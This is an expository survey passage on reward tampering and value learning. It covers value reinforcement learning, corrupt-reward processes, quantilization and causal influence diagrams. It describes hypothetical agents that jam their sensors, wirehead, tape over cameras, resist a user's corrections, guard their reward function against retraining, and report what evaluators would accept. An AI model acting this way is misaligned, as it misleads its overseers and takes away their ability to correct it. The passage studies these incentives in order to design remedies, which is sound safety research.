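$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

By itself, learning a utility function this way is no improvement on maximizing reward. After receiving reward r in state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign s a utility of r, so V(a) is the expected reward.

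Everitt and Hutter show what this leads to in a small chess example, where the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidate utility functions. A loss is worth −1 under the first, which is the true one, and 1 under the second. The agent gives the first a probability of two thirds and the second one third, so it has good reason to avoid losing.

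| Action | Reward the agent expects to see | Value without the constraint | Does the constraint allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

An unconstrained value learner creates evidence for the second utility function because it is easier to satisfy. The agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor to show a reward of 1. That reward is possible after a loss only under the second function, so the agent becomes certain of that function and scores the loss as a complete success.

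Everitt and Hutter expect the same weakness in other forms of value learning, including methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour or advice. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a similar problem with human feedback, where an agent that maximizes its reward function while still learning it can steer the learning by manipulating the person. This is also relevant to practical work, since Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) centred a DeepMind research programme on learned reward functions in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

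### The constraint and the theorem

The remedy is to let the agent consider only actions for which its two predictions agree. An action a is permitted if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward r and every state s that the agent thinks a might lead to. In the chess example, jamming the sensor after a loss fails the test because B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it only one third. The designers don't need a list of forbidden acts, and they don't have to find out which part of the agent's internal description refers to its sensors. The agent can check the condition by comparing two probabilities.

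The constraint builds on Stuart Armstrong's work on agents whose present values bias what they learn to value. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent have this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and Hutter adapted one of his principles, that an agent should not be able to choose an action because it expects the action to shift its beliefs about what is right. Their proof shows that every permitted action satisfies this principle. It applies Bayes' rule to the agent's expected belief in a function u after the reward arrives:

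$$\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u)\,C(u)=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u).$$

Here C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives the state a utility of r, and 0 if it does not. For a permitted action the fraction equals 1, so the expected later belief equals the present one. Substituting this into the value formula gives the main theorem, which is that for every permitted action

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

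The formula no longer contains the reward. The agent chooses states of the world by its current best guess about their utility, so a false reward cannot make an action look better.

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. You don't find out whether there is milk by deciding to open the fridge, but you do when you look inside. Similarly, the reward the agent receives changes its beliefs, even though the agent could not predict the direction of the change.

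Over a longer life, an agent built to maximize the shorter formula would update C after each reward, so its goal would change slightly at every step. It would then have a reason to stop its future selves from learning, as the realistic agent does. The constrained agent avoids this conflict because it is defined to value actions by what it will believe later.

### The toy experiment and the assumptions

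Everitt and Hutter also wrote a small program with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions (accurate, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. An agent could go directly to any state. The ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent first had to infer its beliefs about utility from its reward predictions in two states that the experimenters had marked as having an accurate sensor. It inferred them very precisely, and under most parameter settings the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

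This checks that the algebra works in a program, but it provides little evidence about whether a learning system could get its beliefs into the required form. Everitt and Hutter built B from a correct description of how each sensor condition affects the reward, and elsewhere in the same work they fear that designers will usually be unable to provide one.

The theorem needs B and C to agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this outside small, finite cases. They also assume that at least one action passes the test. That could fail for an agent like AIXI, whose prior excludes almost nothing. Such an agent may assign every action a tiny probability of ending in a state with a broken sensor, and one such state is enough to forbid the action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the theorem would still hold if the condition were met only on average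 over states, or only approximately.

The theorem shows that the constraint removes the incentive to tamper, but the constraint still permits some tampering. Both candidate functions give the neutral chess position a utility of 0, so the constraint permits a sensor stuck at 0 there. (Everitt and Hutter say that it also permits this fault after a loss, but their definition forbids it, since neither function gives a loss a utility of 0.) Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that the agent will not corrupt its sensors without a reason. This is plausible for deliberate rewiring, which takes effort, but less so for damage during ordinary work. The constraint also cannot help if the agent gives much weight to a candidate function that equates utility with the sensor reading, because that function fits every reward the agent could see.

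The largest restriction is that the agent acts only once. An agent that acted repeatedly could prepare a deception over many steps, or break a sensor when the fault makes no difference and benefit later. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) returned to agents that act on a whole history, classified the ways their goals can go wrong, and suggested a remedy for each.

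### What a future is worth when predictions stop

Wyeth and Hutter have since reformulated AIXI to use a utility function, partly out of concern that a reward-maximizing AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. Their version allows a wide range of utility functions over complete histories and does not require the environment to supply a reward. They do not specify which function to use, and the problem of the boxed thermometer remains because the function still takes only actions and observations as input.

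Generalizing AIXI from rewards to utility functions requires deciding how to value a history that is cut short when a program in AIXI's mixture stops producing observations. The standard definition leaves this choice implicit. Martin, Everitt and Hutter treated the missing probability as a chance of death, which requires assigning a utility to every history that might be cut short. With rewards, one can add up those received so far, but a general utility function may not be defined for unfinished histories.

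Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, the hypothesis has stopped being informative, and anything might happen next. They calculate the value with the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and both interpretations give the same value.

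The two interpretations can also lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can safely take a reward of 1 at each step or try for 2, with a one-half chance each time that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the weights add up to 1, so the safe policy is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is interpreted as death, the risky policy is worth only 2/3. Under the other interpretation, the agent counts on at least 1 per step even after the predictions stop, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. The agent then prefers the risky policy, which is worth 4/3.

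Under the worst-case calculation, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, because the worst continuation also falls by 1 per step and every policy loses the same amount. This is a clear advantage over the death interpretation, where the same subtraction can reverse the agent's preferences.

Whichever interpretation one chooses, some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can act only once and receives a utility of 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. Waiting one more step always yields slightly more utility, but waiting forever yields none. They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly.

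Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They mention another option, which goes back to Solomonoff, of ignoring the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescaling the rest so that their predictions add up to 1.

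## What can be learned when the observed reward may be false

Value reinforcement learning protects an agent only if the agent already has a correct description of how its sensors can distort the reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), a team from the Australian National University and DeepMind that included Hutter, studied agents without such a description in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They found that these agents can learn nothing reliable unless their designers can assume something about where the reward is false.

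### True reward and observed reward

Their main example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

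Everitt and colleagues treat the game score as the observed reward and what the designers wanted as the true reward. The two agree on most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

They define a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns this into the number the agent sees:

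$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. If a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always shows the maximum reward of 1, C turns every true reward there into 1. The agent knows which state it is in and sees the observed reward R̂, but never the true reward Ṙ. The same definition covers software bugs, mistaken supervisors and wireheading. Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise because the agent can't average it away. Even after a thousand visits to the shower, the average reading will still be 1.

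The measure of success is regret, which is the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knew the world from the start. For a policy π in a world μ, over t steps, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi')-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi),$$

where Ġ is the expected total of true reward. Worst-case regret is the largest regret in any world of the class 𝓜 that the designers consider possible. It takes no account of how probable that world is.

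### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and 𝓜 allows every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every t,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,t).$$

In words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

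The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state with true reward r in the first world has true reward 1 − r in the mirror image, but a different corruption function makes the agent see the same reward in both. Suppose a robot sees a reward of 1 in both the kitchen and the shower. In the first world the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, and in the mirror image the values are swapped. A robot that spends 70% of its time in the kitchen and the rest in the shower loses 0.3 per step in the first world and 0.7 in the second. However it divides its time between the two rooms, the losses sum to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

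In general, the two regrets add up to the difference between the highest and lowest total reward that any policy could get in the first world. In the world where this difference is largest, it equals the worst policy's regret, and the bound is half of it.

The theorem holds for every policy, so it covers AIXI as well as simple learners, and neither more computation nor more data helps. The loss can also be much larger than the factor of one half implies. Suppose an agent can move freely among 100 states and sees the same reward in all of them. The class then includes a world where only the state the agent visits least has any true reward, and in that world it loses at least 99% of the attainable reward.

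The same problem arises when an agent learns from people. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, mentions a proof that nothing can be learned about a person's reward function from their actions without an assumption about how they are irrational. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a simple example in which an expert's actions are recorded with noise. If the record shows the right action 80% of the time, the errors in the other 20% could come entirely from the expert or entirely from the recording.

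### Why limited corruption does not save a Bayesian agent

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is limited. The designers may know of some safe states where the observed reward is always true, such as the laboratory where they built the agent. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because it is false in the boat race and all their other examples.

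To see how much this helps, they also assumed an easy world, where the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and can stay in any state. Good states are also common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least ½, at least a quarter have one of at least ¾, and so on.

Even in such worlds, two Bayesian agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximizes the observed reward, and the other treats it only as evidence and maximizes the expected true reward. For n risky states and q of at least 2, Everitt and colleagues construct classes of worlds where both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step.

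Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state that its prior and the evidence favour, say the one that shows 1. With two corrupt states, that state may really be worth 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 may be worth 1. The agent sees the same numbers as it would in an honest world, so it stays where it is and loses 0.9 per step forever. (The proof requires that the agent's prior does not leave it indifferent between its best options.)

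This theorem concerns only the worst case. If the agent's prior fairly represents how sensors fail, no other policy has a higher expected true reward than the agent's. The worst case still matters because an agent that maximizes observed reward tends to end up wherever an error has inflated that reward.

### Choosing at random among good states

Quantilization reduces this risk by making the agent choose at random from its better options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the danger was a machine told to make money on the stock market, which would pursue that goal even if it caused a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

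In the version of Everitt and colleagues, the agent first wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At most q of these states are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. Because good states are common, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all the states qualify. If N is the number of states, the long-run regret per step is therefore at most

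$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

A higher threshold gives a better reward if the agent picks an honest state, but it leaves fewer honest states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives a regret of at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

The bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, 0.36 if one in 25 is, and 0.75 if one in four is. In the ten-state example, with two corrupt states, the agent would choose among the five states with an observed reward of 0.6 or more. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so its expected loss is 0.38 per step, compared with 0.9 for the Bayesian agents.

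Choosing random actions is not enough. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an honest state. An agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses at random between the two states has an even chance of ending up in the honest one.

When the agent can't stay in one state, as in most real tasks, it must choose among policies that collect rewards in different states. Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for this case too, but it is often weak, and they describe the procedure as unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that a quantilizing boat racer could give up about 20% of its score and choose from a large range of winning routes. They also suggest that ways of wireheading may be rare, since wireheading may require a deliberate sequence of actions. This is less reassuring for a very capable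 agent, because it could find many such sequences.

### Simulations and later tests of quantilization

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization in a grid of 25 tiles, using the AIXIjs software from Aslanides's thesis. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9 each, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They compared a quantilizing agent with ordinary Q-learning, which took a random action on one step in ten, and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward.

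| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92, so its supervisor would have seen nothing wrong. The quantilizing agents had similar observed rewards but usually much higher true rewards. Their results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

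With one goal tile, the agent should be choosing between the same two tiles at all three thresholds, because empty tiles show a reward of only 0.1. Its average should then be about 0.45, but two of the three results are far below that, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain why. Good tiles are also rare in this grid, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it, and the experiment illustrates the idea without testing the theorem.

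*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested Taylor's original version of quantilization, which imitates a random choice from the best-scoring human demonstrations. An agent that uses the top tenth takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, so it causes at most ten times their average unmeasured harm. Carey showed that this guarantee is lost if the measured reward can underestimate performance by any amount. In three simulated tasks, quantilization did better than maximizing the measured reward. It clearly beat plain imitation in one task and did somewhat worse in the other two.

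Quantilization reduces the agent's performance. The DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this kind of limit sacrifices too much performance for the safety it adds, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate.

### Cross-checking a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower falsifies the reward, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. With decoupled feedback, the agent also receives evaluations of states it is not in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

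Suppose a robot moves between three rooms and knows that its sensors fail in at most one of them. The kitchen is truly worth 0.8, the workshop 0.5 and the shower 0. In each room, the robot receives evaluations of all three:

| Where the robot is | Kitchen | Workshop | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workshop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An ordinary learner would see only the numbers on the diagonal, 0.8, 0.5 and 1, and would stay in the shower. The robot with decoupled feedback can take a majority vote in each column, which gives the correct values. Two of the numbers it received in the shower differed from the majority, so it also knows the shower is the corrupt state. If it had evaluations from only two rooms and they disagreed, it could not tell which was right.

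Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe the reward of each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward then falls to zero.

They also bound the expected learning time at 4D·A^(2D)·N³ steps, where A is the number of actions and D is the diameter. For the three rooms, the bound is 972 steps if the robot can go from any room to any other in one step. For an open grid of 25 tiles with five actions, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The proof uses a random walk, so a sensible explorer would be much faster, but the bound is not a practical guarantee.

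Careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe laboratory meet the condition. Stories can too, because an agent can hear a story about the shower in any room. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers the reward from the actions of a person who knows it, is a borderline case because those actions mostly carry information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give an example where a person tries to leave a state and succeeds half the time, but the agent's sensors there always show the person trying to stay. The agent would see the same thing if the person wanted to stay and succeeded half the time. If the agent thinks sensor faults are unlikely, it will conclude that the person likes the state, and the agent will stay there.

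The majority vote works because the error depends on where the agent is, not on the state it asks about. This is plausible for a faulty sensor but not for a faulty standard of judgment. The CoastRunners scoring program would overvalue the lagoon from anywhere on the course, so querying it from other places would only repeat the error. The designers would need another source, such as a person watching the race. Researchers have since tried decoupled feedback with deep-learning agents.

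*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to detect some corrupt states without outside evaluations. It assumes that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, so a corrupt reward stands out. In two small grids, the researchers' agent learned the best policy despite the corruption, but needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true reward. The researchers had to supply the measure of distance between states that made the corruption stand out.

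### Corruption that the agent causes

In all these results, corruption is a fixed property of each state. An agent can go to a corrupt state and benefit from the error, but it cannot change the corruption function. The results also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, although a fault that falsifies the reward might well falsify the agent's observation of its state too.

Suppose the robot in the three rooms can cut its sensor wire, after which every evaluation shows 1. Describing this with fixed corruption requires counting each room twice, once with the wire intact and once with it cut. Three of the six states are then corrupt, and a guaranteed majority vote would need more than six observing states. If the robot can't repair the wire, cutting it is also a trap, which the theorem excludes. A few states known to be safe would solve the voting problem but would not remove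 the trap.

Everitt and colleagues leave as an open question what happens when the agent's own actions can influence the corruption, as when it builds a delusion box around itself. Their model measures how much true reward an agent loses, but explaining why an agent would plan to tamper also requires a model of how its actions affect the process that produces the reward.

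## Causal diagrams of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models how an agent's actions can affect the process that produces its reward, and examines which designs give the agent a reason to interfere with that process.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Round chance nodes stand for features of the world, square decision nodes for the agent's actions, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it acts.

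The main example is a small grid with rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

$$R=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Two squares of the grid hold the numbers θ, and each number flips between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on its square. The designers mistakenly set the numbers initially to 1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes a user standing on another square, the user corrects them to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

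A diagram of a single step needs four nodes. The action A is a square. The positions of the objects after the action, S, and the two numbers after the action, Θ, are circles. The reward R is a diamond. The arrows form two routes:

$$A\to S\to R,\qquad\qquad A\to\Theta\to R.$$

A variable passes the test if a path along the arrows leads from the decision to the utility through it. S passes, as intended, because the agent is supposed to earn reward by moving objects. Θ passes too, so the agent may also gain by changing what the objects are worth. An ordinary reward-maximizer does best by setting both numbers to 1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it gets 2 per step, whereas it would get 0 under either the original or the corrected numbers. If the agent also scratched the floor as it walked, the diagram would have an arrow from A to the floor but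 none from the floor to R. The floor would fail the test, and the agent would have no reason either to scratch it or to avoid doing so.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supplied the exact definition behind the test. Take an optimal policy and calculate its expected utility. Then calculate it again with one change: the variable X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other action d, and everything else that does not depend on X stays as it was. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for every optimal policy, the results differ for some d:

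$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\mid \text{what the agent knows}\right]\neq\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid \text{what the agent knows}\right].$$

Suppose the agent in the grid steps on the diamond number's square and later has one rock and one diamond in the goal area. Its reward is 2. If Θ had the value it would have had without that step, and everything else stayed the same, the reward would be 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to control Θ.

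Everitt and colleagues proved that if a diagram with one decision has no route from the decision through X to the reward, the agent has no incentive to influence X, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If there is a route, some probabilities and rewards produce the incentive, but others may not. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere. The diagrams are therefore better for ruling out incentives than for proving that they exist. The tampering paper applies the same reasoning to agents that act many times, and calls its nine results claims, not theorems.

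### Two places to tamper

A reward process has a reward function, usually a computer program, and its inputs, usually sensor data. An agent can tamper with either. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could tamper with the reward function by using this bug to rewrite its own score. If the reward function is learned from human feedback, an agent could also tamper with it by influencing that feedback. A self-driving car would tamper with the inputs if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving.

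The CoastRunners boat exploited a badly chosen scoring rule without tampering with the scoring program or its inputs. A design that removed every incentive to tamper would therefore not stop the boat from circling in its lagoon.

What counts as tampering also depends on what the designers intended, because nothing in the grid marks the two number squares as part of a reward function rather than ordinary switches. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the designers to state the conditions under which they expect the reward function to be right. Here the conditions are that the agent stays off the number squares and does not walk around the user, so avoiding a correction also counts as tampering.

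### Judging the future by the present reward function

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for reward tampering while designing the Gödel machine. The agent scores every future it imagines with its current reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows its reward function, since it has to apply the function to imagined states.

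In the diagram, the arrow into each later reward now starts at the present function, Θ₁, instead of the function that will be in place by then. The agent can't change Θ₁, because Θ₁ comes before its action. This removes the short route through the next function, Θ₂, but an agent that acts more than once still has a longer one:

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

The reward function at step 2 determines what the agent will try to do then, which affects where the objects end up. The agent at step 1 judges that outcome by Θ₁. If it takes this effect into account, as the realistic agent did in the theorems on self-modification, it has an incentive to preserve its reward function. In the grid, it avoids tampering by staying off the number squares, but it also resists correction by walking around the user, and goes on collecting rocks.

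This conclusion needs three assumptions, each shown as a missing arrow in the diagram. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world works. And the reward for a future state must depend only on that state, not on the reward function's parameters at the time. Everitt and colleagues say that these assumptions would be easy to miss without a diagram, and that violating them corresponds to real failures. For example, if other agents could read the reward function and would cooperate only if it were friendly, the agent would have a reason to change it. The agent might also change its reward function because the user's reaction would tell it something useful.

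The longer route disappears if the agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ in the agent's planning, though not in reality. The agent then has no incentive to influence its reward function, and this holds without the assumption about information. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption. Q-learning may have this property naturally, while some variants of Sarsa may behave more like the agent that resists.

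In the grid, this agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the number squares. The direct way to the rocks leads past the user, who corrects the numbers, and the agent then collects diamonds as intended. This result depends partly on the layout. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would collect rocks. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area that it later has to clear out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

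Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use an agent's current value estimates to decide which experiences it should learn from. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, their program forecasts the agent's policy with and without learning from it. The program scores both policies by the current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. If those estimates are always within ε of the true value, an accepted experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε. Nothing guarantees that ε is small, and the program needs a starting set of experiences that contain no hacking.

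Their version of rocks and diamonds starts with the right reward, and a switch makes it wrong, so the designers want the agent to be cautious about changes to the reward. In the original grid, the reward is wrong at the start, and the same caution could keep the user from correcting it.

### Learning the reward from the user

An agent that ignores future changes to its goal can't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that expect to learn more about the goal but can't benefit from influencing what they learn.

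In direct learning, the intended reward function Θ* is an unknown fact, and the user's corrections are evidence about it. The arrow into the reward starts at Θ*, and no arrow leads from any action to Θ*. The evidence from the user, D, affects the reward only by informing what the agent does later:

$$A_1\to D_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

The agent therefore has reason to influence the evidence only to make it a better guide to Θ*. Suppose it thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the right target. A diamond in the goal area is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. If it first visits a user it trusts, it will know which objects to push, and each one will be worth 1. So it goes to the user as soon as possible. It gains nothing by stepping on the number squares, because those numbers no longer determine what it maximizes.

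The three assumptions still apply, with the user's data in place of the reward function. The agent must also interpret the data correctly, which is a harder requirement to meet. It never observes Θ* or the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience within the model how reliable the user is, and the designers have to specify this instead.

Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that rocks are the target, and its designers have told it that the user's corrections are right 80% of the time. If the user says diamonds, the probability of diamonds rises only to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, and the agent goes on collecting rocks. With a reliability of 95%, it would rise to about 68%, and the agent would switch. Such an agent does not resist correction, but it may ignore a correction it judges uninformative, and a wrong reliability figure from the designers can cause this. The stated reliability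 must also account for tampering, so that the agent discounts evidence it has corrupted itself. The unconstrained value learner in the work on value reinforcement learning does not discount such evidence, and believes the result after jamming its own sensor.

An agent that wants information can also be dangerous. It might interrogate the user by force to learn more about their preferences, and the diagram would show nothing wrong, since the answers would be informative.

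The other proposal does not require specifying the user's reliability. The agent maximizes the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy from the start. The diagram contains two copies of the world. The real copy supplies the positions of the objects, and the imagined copy supplies the reward function. The agent's real actions have no arrows into the imagined copy. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the numbers can work out that the numbers would then give more reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The method requires the user to respond by the same rules in both worlds, and it can take a lot of computation.

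Such an agent ignores any real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined world, where the agent follows a harmless policy. Suppose the user sees the diamonds scratch the floor as the agent pushes them, and tells it to stop. Under the harmless policy, no diamond would have moved and the user would not have complained, so the agent carries on.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent learns about its goal in one of these ways but plans as if nobody will ever change the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that just returns the current reward function, and the agent will then accept corrections.

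### False inputs and rewards computed from beliefs

None of this protects the inputs. In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest camera view of the goal area, and the camera shows only four squares near the agent. Two special squares let the agent tape a picture of a diamond or a rock over part of the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four parts with pictures of diamonds and walking to the goal area. The route now runs through the relation between the world and the camera image, which the agent can alter:

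$$A_1\to\Theta^{O}_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations however it likes, is the extreme case of tampering with the reward function's input. In a simpler case, an agent changes that input by putting tape over its camera lens. The tape also blinds the agent, which gives it some reason to leave the lens alone. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can cover that one and still see.

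One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations, as Dewey's observation-utility agent does. In this grid, a reward function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right, and then stops. Everitt and colleagues note that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task. But designers who could write down that policy could program it directly and would not need a reward.

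Their more practical remedy, which follows Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The arrow into the reward starts at the belief B instead of the camera image. An agent that saw the diamond before taping a picture over the lens still believes the diamond is where it was, so it gets no reward for the picture. This works in the grid because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it with a fifth picture, which removes all the others. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps the agent predict what it will see later. If no future observation could reveal where the diamond was, a model trained to predict observations would not need to represent its location.

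The agent now has a new target, the predictive model that turns observations into beliefs. Suppose the belief is a pair of numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means the diamond is probably in the goal area. If further training reversed the order of the numbers, the same pair would mean the diamond probably isn't there, and an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its predictive model by resisting further training. An agent that plans as if the model will never change has no such incentive, provided the model affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward function stays fixed.

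That agent will do the intended task only if the reward function interprets its beliefs correctly. Otherwise it can collect reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Correct interpretation is hard to achieve if the beliefs are in a neural network.

Designers might instead train the agent to report its beliefs, but a recent theorem limits what this could guarantee. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Everitt co-wrote, proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce honest reports, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The agent may learn to give the answer that its evaluators would accept. If the evaluators of the grid agent checked its answers against the camera, an agent that reported where it believed the diamond was would give the same answers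 as one that reported what the camera would show, until there was tape on the lens. Such training could still have a good chance of success, and the theorem does not cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings. Still, it makes belief-based rewards look like a less complete solution than they did in 2019.

### From incentives to behaviour

Under an earlier, looser definition by Everitt and others, also from 2019, an agent had an incentive on a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this includes things the agent has no means of bringing about. A chess program would always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They also required a route from the decision to the variable. For a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks, the older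 test picks out the user's original opinions, which the system can't affect. The newer test picks out the opinions the user holds after reading the posts, where manipulation could occur. The 2021 text of the tampering paper already uses the newer test, so the objection doesn't affect its claims.

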